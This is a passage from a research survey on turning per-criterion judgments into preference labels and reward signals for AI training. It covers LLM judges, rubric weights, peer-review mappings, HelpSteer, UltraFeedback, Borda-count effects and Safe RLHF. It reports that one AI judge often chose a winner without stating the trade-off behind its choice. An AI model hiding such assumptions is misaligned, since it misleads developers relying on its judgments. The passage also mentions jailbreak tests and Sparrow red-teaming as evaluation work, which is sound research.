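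To rule out misreading, the researchers gave six open-weight models only a list of which response was better on each criterion. They instructed the models to answer "underdetermined" if each response was better on at least one criterion, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting. With reasoning off or unavailable, the models correctly judged every pair with a dominant response or an exact tie, but still picked a winner in between 9 and 81 per cent of the conflict pairs.

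Some of those choices depended only on which response came first. When the researchers swapped the order, 577 choices stayed with the same response. In all 577, the models chose the response that led on more criteria, although the instructions prohibited this majority rule.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. In a second test with three models and every possible pattern on five criteria, the models wrongly picked a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments with reasoning off, and in 2 of 9,720 with it on.

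Reasoning can't supply a trade-off that nobody has stated, though. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflict pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. Without any rule for trade-offs, it picked one in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption its choice depended on. Human annotators also make unstated trade-offs when they give an overall verdict, so picking a winner isn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer who wrote the rubric to control the trade-offs may not realize that the judge has supplied them.

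Even when a model applies the rule correctly, the label depends on its judgments of the individual criteria. Another test used 23 conflict pairs from MultiPref on which all four annotators agreed about which response was better on each criterion. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own judgments of the criteria, in which one response dominated.

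Some systems deliberately leave the trade-off between criteria to the judge. *PaTaRM* (2025) describes a reward model that has no explicit weights and relies on a language model to balance the criteria as it scores. Some evidence suggests that this can predict human preferences slightly better than a weighted sum. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a study of preferences between coding answers, an AI judge scored each answer separately on a list of criteria. Adding the scores with equal weights predicted 47.5 per cent of human preferences, using weights chosen by a language model predicted 49.6 per cent, and replacing the sum with a final AI comparison predicted 50.3 per cent. A related method that compared the two answers on each criterion reached 61.8 per cent. The combination rule made much less difference than whether the judge compared the answers side by side on each criterion, although the two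 methods may also have differed in how they produced their criteria.

### Overall and separate scoring by automated raters

Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't reliably make AI raters agree more with human raters either. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared holistic rubrics, which have one overall score, with analytic rubrics, which have a separate score for each criterion. The AI raters were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both much weaker than current models.

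One of their datasets has 250 responses to written instructions. Three experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how well the AI raters' ordering of the responses matched the experts'. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| What the AI rater did | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
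|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Answered each question in a separate request | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Answered all the questions in one request | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the analytic rubric did worse partly because they scored it by the share of yes answers, which gives trivial and essential requirements the same weight. Equal weighting can't explain the drop between the last two rows, because both used the same rule. When the models answered all the questions at once, they answered yes far too often, perhaps because one yes made the next more likely.

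The tau between the experts' overall scores and their own shares of yes answers was only 0.53. Either some questions mattered much more to them than others, or their overall scores reflected things the questions didn't cover.

When GPT-4o scored student essays using separate requests and no added examples, it agreed with people better on four of five criteria than on the overall score for one writing task, but worse on every criterion for the other two tasks. The researchers used Pareto dominance to compare the criteria with an overall score because the two rubrics covered slightly different qualities and they didn't want to invent weights. This cautious method tends to understate how similar the two kinds of scoring are, because a disagreement on a single criterion is enough to remove an essay's dominance.

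### Problems with weights chosen in advance

When all criteria have equal weight, a quality counts for more if more criteria cover it. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes two resulting problems. Several minor criteria, such as formatting and tone, can together outweigh an essential one. And if two criteria describe the same quality, a response gets credit for it twice.

Weights written by experts have their own problems. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked whether the criteria with the most points were the ones that mattered most. For each task, GPT-5.5 invented a panel of five experts, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task about emergency heart care, and each simulated expert said whether each criterion was essential. If n of N experts call a criterion essential, its score is

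(n − N/2) / (N/2)

which runs from −1 to 1. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the correlation between these scores and the weights was negative, so the rubric tended to give more points to less essential criteria. Since the panel was simulated, the finding shows a disagreement between human experts and an AI model about what matters. It doesn't show which of them was right, but a developer would probably want to look at those ten rubrics again.

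Aich and colleagues also measure the largest share of the total score that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If all the weights are positive, that share is 1 minus the smallest weight on an essential criterion. With the weights in the drain example, a response could ignore safety and keep 90 per cent of the points. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs to give safety either a larger weight or a veto.

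Adding up points also treats criteria as unrelated. Suppose a medical rubric gives one point for the right diagnosis and another for explaining why the diagnosis fits. A response with the wrong diagnosis and a fluent explanation of it might still earn the second point. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes making a graph of which criteria depend on which and using it to adjust the criterion scores before computing the weighted total.

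### Estimating weights from overall verdicts

If the same annotators give criterion judgments and verdicts, a developer can estimate the weights instead of choosing them. Logistic regression, the usual tool, assumes that

P(A preferred) = σ( Σ_k β_k d_k )

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry loss, and finds the values of β that make the annotators' verdicts most probable. If β is 1.2 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, a point of accuracy is worth three points of clarity. A response that leads by one point on accuracy and trails by two on clarity then has a 60 per cent chance of winning.

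A reliable estimate requires enough conflict pairs, in which the criteria favor different responses, and MultiPref has few of them. When one response dominates, the verdict gives little information about the trade-off between criteria. A halo effect would make the estimate less reliable still, because the regression would then be measuring how annotators fill in the form to match a choice they have already made.

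One set of weights may also be wrong for many prompts, since brevity matters more in a text message than in a legal memo. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, was an early attempt to deal with this. It used a small network to set the weights on its criterion scores based on the prompt.

More recent methods weight the criteria in a rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* trains a network on pairs of responses to give each criterion a positive weight, based on the criterion's type and the AI judge's scores. Compared with equal weights, the learned weights improved the benchmark's "Exact" score in nine of ten settings and lowered it by 0.19 points in the tenth. The benchmark's official weights improved it in four settings, lowered it in four and made no difference in two. *Not All Criteria Matter* estimates the weights without verdicts, from the prompt and the rubric alone, and applies the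 same weights to every response to that prompt.

The improvements in nine settings favor adaptive weights, but they come from AI judges' scores on one benchmark. Because a network sets these weights anew for each prompt, they are also harder to inspect than a fixed list, which a user or regulator can read and challenge.

### One mapping for all reviewers

Scientific conferences have faced the problem of combining criteria into one verdict for longer than AI developers have. Reviewers score a paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, then recommend whether to accept it. Two reviewers who give identical criterion scores may make different recommendations, which researchers call commensuration bias.

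The organizers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, told reviewers how to combine their criterion scores into a recommendation. They wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so reviewers were to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that the rule would also strongly accept a boring paper whose only merit was its clear writing.

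Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia instead learn one rule from everyone's reviews. If reviewer i gives paper a the criterion scores x_ia and the recommendation y_ia, they look for the mapping f that minimizes

Σ_i Σ_a | y_ia − f(x_ia) |

The only restriction on f is that raising a criterion score must never lower the recommendation. The developer (in this case, the conference) then replaces each reviewer's recommendation with f(x_ia). Reviewers still decide how novel or rigorous a paper is, but they no longer decide how much novelty should count.

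The formula uses plain differences instead of squares for a reason. The researchers considered a whole family of formulas, which raise each reviewer's errors to one power and then combine reviewers using another. They asked for three properties:

- If all reviewers make the same recommendation for a paper, the mapping should too.
- If one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as good as another's at every position, it should not end up with a lower score.
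- No reviewer should be able to pull the results closer to their own view by misreporting their recommendations.

Only the formula above has all three properties. With squared errors, the result for a single paper is an average. If one reviewer thinks a paper deserves 1 and a colleague gives it 0, the first reviewer can report 2 and move the result from 0.5 to 1. Another member of the family, which adds up each reviewer's straight-line distance from the result, can give a paper with recommendations of 2, 0 and 0 a lower score than one with 1, 0 and 0.

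The proof assumes that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores and disagree only about the recommendation. In that case the formula gives each paper the median recommendation. In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) criticize both the assumption and the use of the median. A median can miss clear differences. For example, it is 8 for recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8, and also for 8, 8, 9 and 8. They prove that any continuous method that respects unanimity and always registers such differences will give reviewers a reason to misreport.

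Their second objection matters more for preference data. When reviewers differ on the criteria, the protection against misreporting fails, and a slight misreport can sometimes change the result substantially. MultiPref's annotators disagree a lot about the criteria, so a developer who adopted the method would not get the protection that was the original reason for using it.

On 9,197 reviews from the 2017 IJCAI conference, the learned mapping differed from reviewers' actual recommendations by an average of about half a point on a ten-point scale. This is a close fit, but the researchers measured it on the same reviews they had used to learn the mapping. Its list of accepted papers would have overlapped with the real one by 79.2 per cent, replacing about 135 of the 649 papers. Some of that difference must have causes other than the mapping, since the real decisions didn't simply follow the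 median score.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, developed a successor that can learn any rule of this kind but favors a weighted sum unless the data justify something more complicated. On 75,859 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, a pure weighted sum did worst of the versions they tried. An extra point on one criterion raised the recommendation by about 0.4 points if the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2 out of 4, and by about 1.2 if they had 3 or 4. The reviewers were closer to applying an all-must-pass rule, where a high score on one criterion counts for little unless the other scores are also high.

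In Tripadvisor hotel ratings, by contrast, a step from one to two stars for service changed the overall rating much more than a step from four to five, as if a bad enough score acted as a partial veto. But a weighted sum still predicted the overall ratings fairly well. Its squared error on the 2019 reviews was 0.245, and Kitch and Shah estimate that a better rule could remove only about 0.04 of that. The rest arises because guests who gave the same criterion scores gave different overall ratings, which no shared rule can predict.

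### What a shared mapping removes

A single mapping from criterion scores to overall scores makes labels more consistent by overriding people whose priorities differ from the group's. Suppose five reviewers agree that a paper is highly novel but poorly tested. Three care most about novelty and recommend an 8, and two care most about testing and recommend a 3. The method of Noothigattu and colleagues gives every review with those criterion scores an 8, so the minority's priorities have no effect on any paper of this kind. Minimizing squared error would instead give a 6, which takes account of the minority but matches no reviewer's recommendation.

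A shared mapping also removes the covariance gap, the part of the average verdict that arises when annotators who give a criterion the most weight also rate it differently from the others. The gap may be worth keeping if, for example, the annotators who give medical accuracy the most weight are doctors.

Some reviewers depart from the mapping for good reasons that they can't record on the form. Kitch and Shah estimate that replacing each ICLR reviewer's rating with the shared mapping's prediction would change 16 per cent of acceptance decisions, under a simple model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. They acknowledge that a reviewer may have considered something outside the three criteria. Rounding probably also explains part of the gap between ratings and predictions. Reviewers could choose only even numbers from 0 to 10, while the mapping can predict any value in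 between, so ratings would differ from predictions by about half a point on average even if reviewers followed the mapping exactly. The actual average difference was 0.9 points.

Learning a separate mapping for each person would avoid these losses, but Noothigattu and colleagues rejected the idea because most reviewers had judged fewer than ten papers. They suggest learning one mapping for each subgroup, such as theorists and experimentalists. Pan and colleagues had more success with individuals in MultiPref because they looked only for a range of weights consistent with each person's choices. They found one for 78 of 80 people, but no fixed weights fit the choices of the other two.

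Whether a developer should accept the losses depends on who has the right to set the trade-off. If accuracy counts twice as much as brevity under the guidelines, an annotator who weighs them equally has made a mistake, and a shared rule corrects it. But if the aim is to find out what users prefer, the same correction replaces some users' preferences with those of others. The organizers of AAAI 2022 used the learned mapping only to identify reviews that departed sharply from it. A developer could likewise send unusual annotations to a second person before changing any labels.

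## Reward models trained on criterion ratings and on overall preferences

The choice between criterion ratings and overall verdicts matters to a developer mainly if it changes the reward model. A fair test needs both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test in 2024, when they trained reward models on HelpSteer2's five attribute ratings and on preferences from the same annotators. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate.

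### Ratings and preferences in HelpSteer2

The pooled preference between two responses correlated at 0.90 with the difference between their helpfulness ratings. The preferences seemed to add the most information when those ratings tied. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of tied pairs, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that comparisons can reveal differences that a five-point scale misses.

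That figure is hard to interpret, because the team's procedure can turn random answers into a consistent preference. Annotators could not call a tie. If they see no difference and pick "slightly better" for one response at random, three annotators will all pick the same response a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three always pick the same response, and the team kept only the three most similar verdicts, so every such pair would end up with a preference. Some of the 45.5 per cent may also be agreement about length, which the guidelines used as a tie-breaker.

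Annotators also wrote down the reasons for their preferences, which an AI model then classified. Helpfulness came up in 77.5 per cent of the reasons, correctness in 61.4 per cent, coherence in 30.3 per cent, verbosity in 23.6 per cent and complexity in 8.0 per cent. Complexity ratings are therefore unlikely to improve a prediction of the overall preference.

To compare the labels as training data, the team trained all the reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench. Each of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks has a better and a worse response to a prompt, and the benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. The overall figure is the average across four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

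| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings alone | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences with their strength (scaled Bradley–Terry) | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |

A score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so no model is clearly best among those trained on five attributes, on helpfulness alone, and on preferences with their strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels doesn't matter much, as long as the training loss uses all the information in them. The model trained on preferences without their strength scored lower, which fits that conclusion.

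The result for the five attributes is weaker than it looks. To combine the model's five predicted ratings into one score, the team tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and kept the one that did best on RewardBench itself. One option was to put all the weight on helpfulness. Even though the team could weight the extra criteria in whatever way suited the test, the model did no better than one trained on helpfulness alone.

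Training on the ratings first and then on the preferences gave the best score in the table, and a control experiment suggests that the improvement came from the preferences. When the team used pairs made from the helpfulness ratings in the second stage instead, the score was 92.9, no better than after the first stage. The real preferences raised it to 93.7. The gain is small, but it is better evidence that the preferences contain something the ratings lack than the 45.5 per cent figure is.

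How the team combined its annotators' judgments mattered at least as much as what it asked them. The model that scored 93.7 was trained on the filtered preferences. The score fell to 92.7 when the team put the disputed pairs back in, and to 92.3 when it also used every verdict instead of the three most similar. The total drop was 1.4 points, compared with a gap of 0.3 between the models trained on helpfulness ratings and on preferences.

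The team also trained language models on the pairs with direct preference optimization. Models trained on real preferences scored higher than those trained on pairs made from ratings on AlpacaEval 2 (40.4 against 32.6) and Arena Hard (52.8 against 47.7), but the two hardly differed on MT-Bench (8.66 against 8.61). An AI judge compares two responses on the first two benchmarks, while on MT-Bench it rates one response at a time. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that comparison labels helped most when the test also used comparisons. MT-Bench is small, though, with only 160 prompts.

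### How far the HelpSteer2 result reaches

Helpfulness is close to an overall rating, so most of this experiment compares two ways of asking for an overall judgment. Only the five-attribute model tests whether separate criteria help, and annotators may have had little to add in the other ratings after rating helpfulness.

The same annotators also gave both kinds of label in one sitting, ratings first, so they may have matched their preferences to their ratings. A separate group asked only for preferences would probably have produced a correlation below 0.90, and their labels might have added more to the ratings.

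The preference models also learned from about a third fewer prompts than the rating models, because the ratings cover 10,681 prompts but only 7,118 preference pairs remained after filtering. The team trained each reward model several times with different settings and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. This makes all the scores somewhat too high, and differences of a few tenths of a point even less meaningful.

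### Half the labels changed in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) offers a more direct comparison between an overall score and an average of separate criteria, although GPT-4 gave all the ratings. The dataset has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. In one request, GPT-4 rated all four responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In separate requests, it critiqued each response and gave it an overall score.

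A team at Hugging Face, an AI company, used the overall scores to train a small chatbot called Zephyr, treating the response with the highest score as the preferred one. Argilla, a data annotation company, later found that some responses with the top score of 10 had highly negative critiques. It made new pairs using the average of the four criterion ratings and trained its own chatbot, Notus, on them. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, switching to the average changed the preferred response for around 30,000 of 63,000 prompts, or 48 per cent.

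Two unrelated ways of picking one response out of four would disagree 75 per cent of the time, so 48 per cent is high for two scores from the same AI model. Faulty scores explain only a small part of this disagreement. Argilla's model card for *notus-7b-v1* lists about 2,000 problematic examples. Many of the other disagreements probably involve ties or near-ties, since responses scored in whole numbers often tie for first.

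Three teams compared models trained on criterion ratings with models trained on overall preferences. Cui and colleagues trained reward models and tested them on human preferences. Argilla compared Notus with Zephyr. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a larger chatbot on 60,908 pairs of each kind and averaged its results over six areas, including reasoning and safety.

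| Test | Overall score | Average of four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues: reward model accuracy on four human datasets | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Argilla: AlpacaEval win rate | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Argilla: MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Ivison and colleagues: average over six areas | 60.3 | 61.0 |

The average of the criteria does slightly better on three of the four tests, but each comparison has a weakness. Argilla's 0.8-point difference on AlpacaEval could be due to chance, since the test has only 805 prompts. In its model description, Argilla says the preference data is the only difference between the two chatbots, but in its announcement it also mentions corrections to the training settings.

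In the reward model test, about three-quarters of the difference comes from one dataset, WebGPT, where accuracy was 65.2 per cent with the criteria and 62.0 per cent with the overall score. Both reward models had also trained on human labels from the other three sources, which left less room for the UltraFeedback labels to make a difference there. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate criteria may be more precise, or that GPT-4 may have applied a steadier standard because it rated all four responses together on the criteria but gave overall scores one response at a time. The experiment can't separate these explanations. When Song and colleagues tested human translators, the side-by-side view by itself raised agreement.

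Ivison and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled of the three training comparisons, but it uses the same GPT-4 scores, so it has the same problem. With criterion ratings, their model gained about 2 points each in reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, and lost less than a point in factuality, coding and safety. They conclude that criterion-by-criterion annotation works best. They also note that the original HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did about as well as a dataset of 158,530 pairs with only overall judgments. Those two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so this result adds little support.

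Changing half of the labels therefore moved most results by about a point. That isn't surprising if many of the changed labels involved responses of nearly equal quality, because either choice would teach the model much the same thing. Benchmark averages can also hide a change in priorities. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) looks for such a change by checking UltraFeedback's labels against other reward models on 500 random pairs from a widely used version with one preferred response per prompt. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of the pairs, but a model that scores only safety agreed on 45.2 per cent.

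The low figure makes sense because none of UltraFeedback's four criteria is safety. It is only slightly below the 50 per cent expected from unrelated labels, and a random prompt often raises no safety issue. The result suggests that safety had little influence on the labels, and is only weak evidence that they favored unsafe responses. A developer who wanted safety to count would have needed to add it to the criteria before combining them.

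### What HelpSteer3 collected instead

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the next dataset in the HelpSteer series, which has 40,476 pairs of responses and no attribute ratings. Three to five people judged each pair, each giving one overall preference and a reason of a sentence or two. The team said it wanted harder and more varied tasks, and annotators qualified to judge them. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge responses in other languages. After the HelpSteer2 results, the team also had little reason to pay for five ratings of every response.

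By then RewardBench was no longer very useful. The best reward models scored above 95 per cent, and some tasks contained unintended clues to the answer. In the mathematics tasks, for example, the correct answer appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the format. GPT-4 had also labeled the better response in some of the hard chat tasks, which favored reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

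RM-Bench and JudgeBench are harder than RewardBench. For its chat tasks, RM-Bench takes a good response and inserts an error, sometimes by changing a single word. It also varies the length and formatting of both responses, so the wrong one is sometimes longer and more polished. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct from incorrect answers in areas such as logic and coding. The final version of the HelpSteer2 model scored 94.1 on RewardBench but only 70.7 on RM-Bench and 66.9 on JudgeBench.

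| Preference pairs used for training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, English (general, science and code) | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, all pairs | 78.5 | 68.9 |

These four models were all trained on overall preferences, starting from the same language model. The results show that better preference data helps, but they don't show how preferences compare with criterion ratings. Nobody seems to have repeated the HelpSteer2 comparison on the newer tests, which might detect a difference too small for RewardBench.

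Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on the code pairs scored 65.5 on RM-Bench's coding tasks, below the 68.5 of a model trained only on the science pairs. The coding tasks count only correctness, which the code annotators had combined with readability. Because each annotator gave a single verdict, the team could not separate correctness from comments and style, whereas separate ratings would have let it train a second model on correctness alone.

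The table also shows that adding data can make a reward model worse. The model trained on all the pairs scored lower on both tests than either the English model or the model for other languages. Those two models differed in how much response length affected their accuracy. When both responses were short, each model preferred the correct one about 85 per cent of the time. When the wrong response was long and the correct one short, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent, but the other model's fell only to 78.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues think this difference could explain why combining the data hurt, because the combined model had to learn a single preference about length from two sets of labels that implied different ones.

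### One score for annotators with different criteria

A reward model usually receives no information about who gave a label or what that person cared about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled verdicts ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

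Suppose a prompt has three responses. A is accurate but long, B is short with a small error, and C is medium in length with several errors. Sixty per cent of annotators care about accuracy and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 per cent care about brevity and rank them B, C, A. So 60 per cent prefer A to B, and the same 60 per cent prefer A to C. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B gets the highest fitted score, at 0.31, compared with 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

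| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first response | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages in the middle column, so the model settles for a compromise. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows which one. For each response a, the best scores satisfy

Σ_b σ( r_a − r_b ) = Σ_b p(a, b)

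where b runs over the other responses and p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The model's predicted wins for a response must therefore add up to its actual wins. A's actual wins are 60 + 60 = 120, and its predicted wins are 42 + 78 = 120. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins in total, because it has a better chance against every rival. It must therefore have more actual wins too. B has 40 + 100 = 140 and C has 40, so the order is B, A, C. Dividing each total by two gives the average share of annotators who prefer the response to a rival, which is its Borda count.

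C decides the outcome even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. With C in the data, B gains more than A, because everyone prefers B to C. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example with the same structure in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, in which five people choose between colors. They argue that a model should follow the majority in such cases, and they recommend a rule called a maximal lottery. The rule always picks the response that beats every rival, if there is one. Otherwise it chooses at random, with probabilities that no other lottery can beat in a majority vote.

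A isn't obviously the better answer, though, because every annotator ranks B first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last. A maximal lottery would pick A every time, and the annotators who care about brevity would have no influence. B may be the sensible compromise if its error is trivial, but clearly not if the error is dangerous.

Comparisons alone can't settle this, because they don't show how large each difference is. Suppose each group rates the responses from 0 to 4 on the quality it cares about.

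| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity group (40%) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy group (60%), if B's error is small | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average, if B's error is small | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy group (60%), if B's error is serious | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, if B's error is serious | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

B has the highest average rating if its error is small, and A does if the error is serious. The pairwise verdicts are the same in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would put B first either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons, even with unlimited data. A model trained on the ratings to minimize squared error does recover it.

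One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority find the information very valuable, so average ratings would favor including it, even though comparisons would favor leaving it out. But averaging gives the most influence to people with extreme ratings, which is also a weakness.

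Reward models trained on criterion ratings and on overall preferences agree when annotators differ only by random noise that affects every response in the same way. Different criteria don't meet this condition because they favor some responses over others.

### Voting before training

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training on human preferences works so well in practice if it can pass over the majority's choice. They answer that each pair usually gets only one label, so the share of annotators who prefer a response is always 0 or 100 per cent, and the Borda count becomes a count of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons has the most wins, so the model ranks it first. The same is true if several people label each pair and the developer trains on the majority vote.

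The order of aggregation therefore matters here too. In the example, training on every individual vote puts B first, while training on the majority vote of all annotators for each pair puts A first, with two wins to B's one.

But the proof applies to the labels in the dataset, and a single label may not match what most people think. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs, A wins both its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, B wins both of its own 40 per cent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 per cent of the time.

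Reward models also generalize from one prompt to another. Suppose A, B and C are three kinds of response that occur under thousands of similar prompts. With one random annotator per pair, 60 per cent of the labels will favor A over B, so the model receives the same mixture of labels as before and ranks B first. A needs to win more than two-thirds of the labels in each of its comparisons to overtake B, and small panels may not be enough to achieve this. The majority of a three-person panel favors A 65 per cent of the time, which is just too low. The majority of a five-person panel favors A 68 per cent of the time, which is enough to rank A first.

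Both this calculation and the original theorem simplify how reward models work. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. A real model computes its scores from features of the text. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

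Another difference from voting is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of responses, and that range shifts during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which includes an annotator's rubric among the possible hidden contexts, cites Dai and Fleisig on this point. A response's Borda count depends on the responses it is compared with, so the winner can depend on which models wrote them.

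### Mixing answers to two different questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real data. They used HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in the other. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. The combined data didn't indicate which criterion each choice was based on. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

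| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judges helpfulness nearly as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it scores the harmful response higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. A detailed answer to a dangerous question rates well on helpfulness and badly on the other criterion, and the pooled labels don't show which criterion should take priority.

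To detect such conflicts, the team trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The range is wide when similar responses received conflicting labels. In one version, differences between the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that annotators were applying different criteria, even without a record of those criteria.

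The range can also make the model more cautious. In another version, ranking responses by the bottom of their range instead of the average reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the model preferred the harmful response from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But this method penalizes every kind of disagreement, so it would lower the score of a joke that some people love and others hate, as well as that of a dangerous recipe. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer who knows which question each annotator answered can instead train a separate model for each criterion and combine their scores explicitly.

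## Keeping criteria separate while training the model

A developer who uses a separate reward model for each criterion never has to merge the labels. The developer applies the combination rule only during training, to turn the reward models' scores for a new response into one reward. This is a version of the premise-based procedure in which each reward model pools the annotators' judgments on one criterion.

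Weights on reward model scores can be misleading, though, because the Bradley–Terry loss produces wider score gaps on criteria where annotators agree more. If 90 per cent of annotators pick the same response on safety and 75 per cent pick the same one on helpfulness, safety has twice the influence under equal weights, even if nobody thinks safety matters more.

Three early systems, from 2022 and 2023, each handled the combination differently.

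### Rule violations in Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot for answering factual questions. Annotators had two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next turns. In the other, they saw one of 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then said whether it had.

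The team used the overall verdicts from the first task to train preference reward models. They used the answers from the second task to train a rule model, which takes a rule and a conversation and predicts whether the chatbot broke the rule. The reward during training combined the predictions of both kinds of model, so a response received a higher reward if people would probably prefer it and a lower one if it probably broke a rule.

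People preferred the trained Sparrow's responses to those of simpler versions more often than not. When annotators tried to make it break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. That figure depends on how hard they tried, and each annotator judged their own attempt. Glaese and colleagues also warn that the 23 rules are incomplete. They found that their training could amplify some biases that appear only across many responses, so checking single conversations against rules can't detect them.

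### Harmlessness as a constraint

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and as unsafe otherwise. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

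The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model R, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. The goal was to

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

where E is the average over prompts and responses, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Comparisons alone can't supply the fixed zero point that the limit needs, so Dai and colleagues added the safety labels to the cost model's loss:

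L = −log σ( C(more harmful) − C(less harmful) ) − Σ log σ( s · C(y) )

The sum covers both responses, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The second term pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

During training, the language model maximizes E[R] − λ(E[C] + d). The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. The model therefore always learns from a weighted sum, but the weight on harm depends on how harmful the model is at the time. The team also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low weights sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and very high weights did the reverse. GPT-4 judged that even the moderate weights improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did. In an idealized version of this problem, some fixed weight would lead to the same final model,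 so the multiplier's advantage may come from adjusting during training or from reaching a value that the team didn't try.

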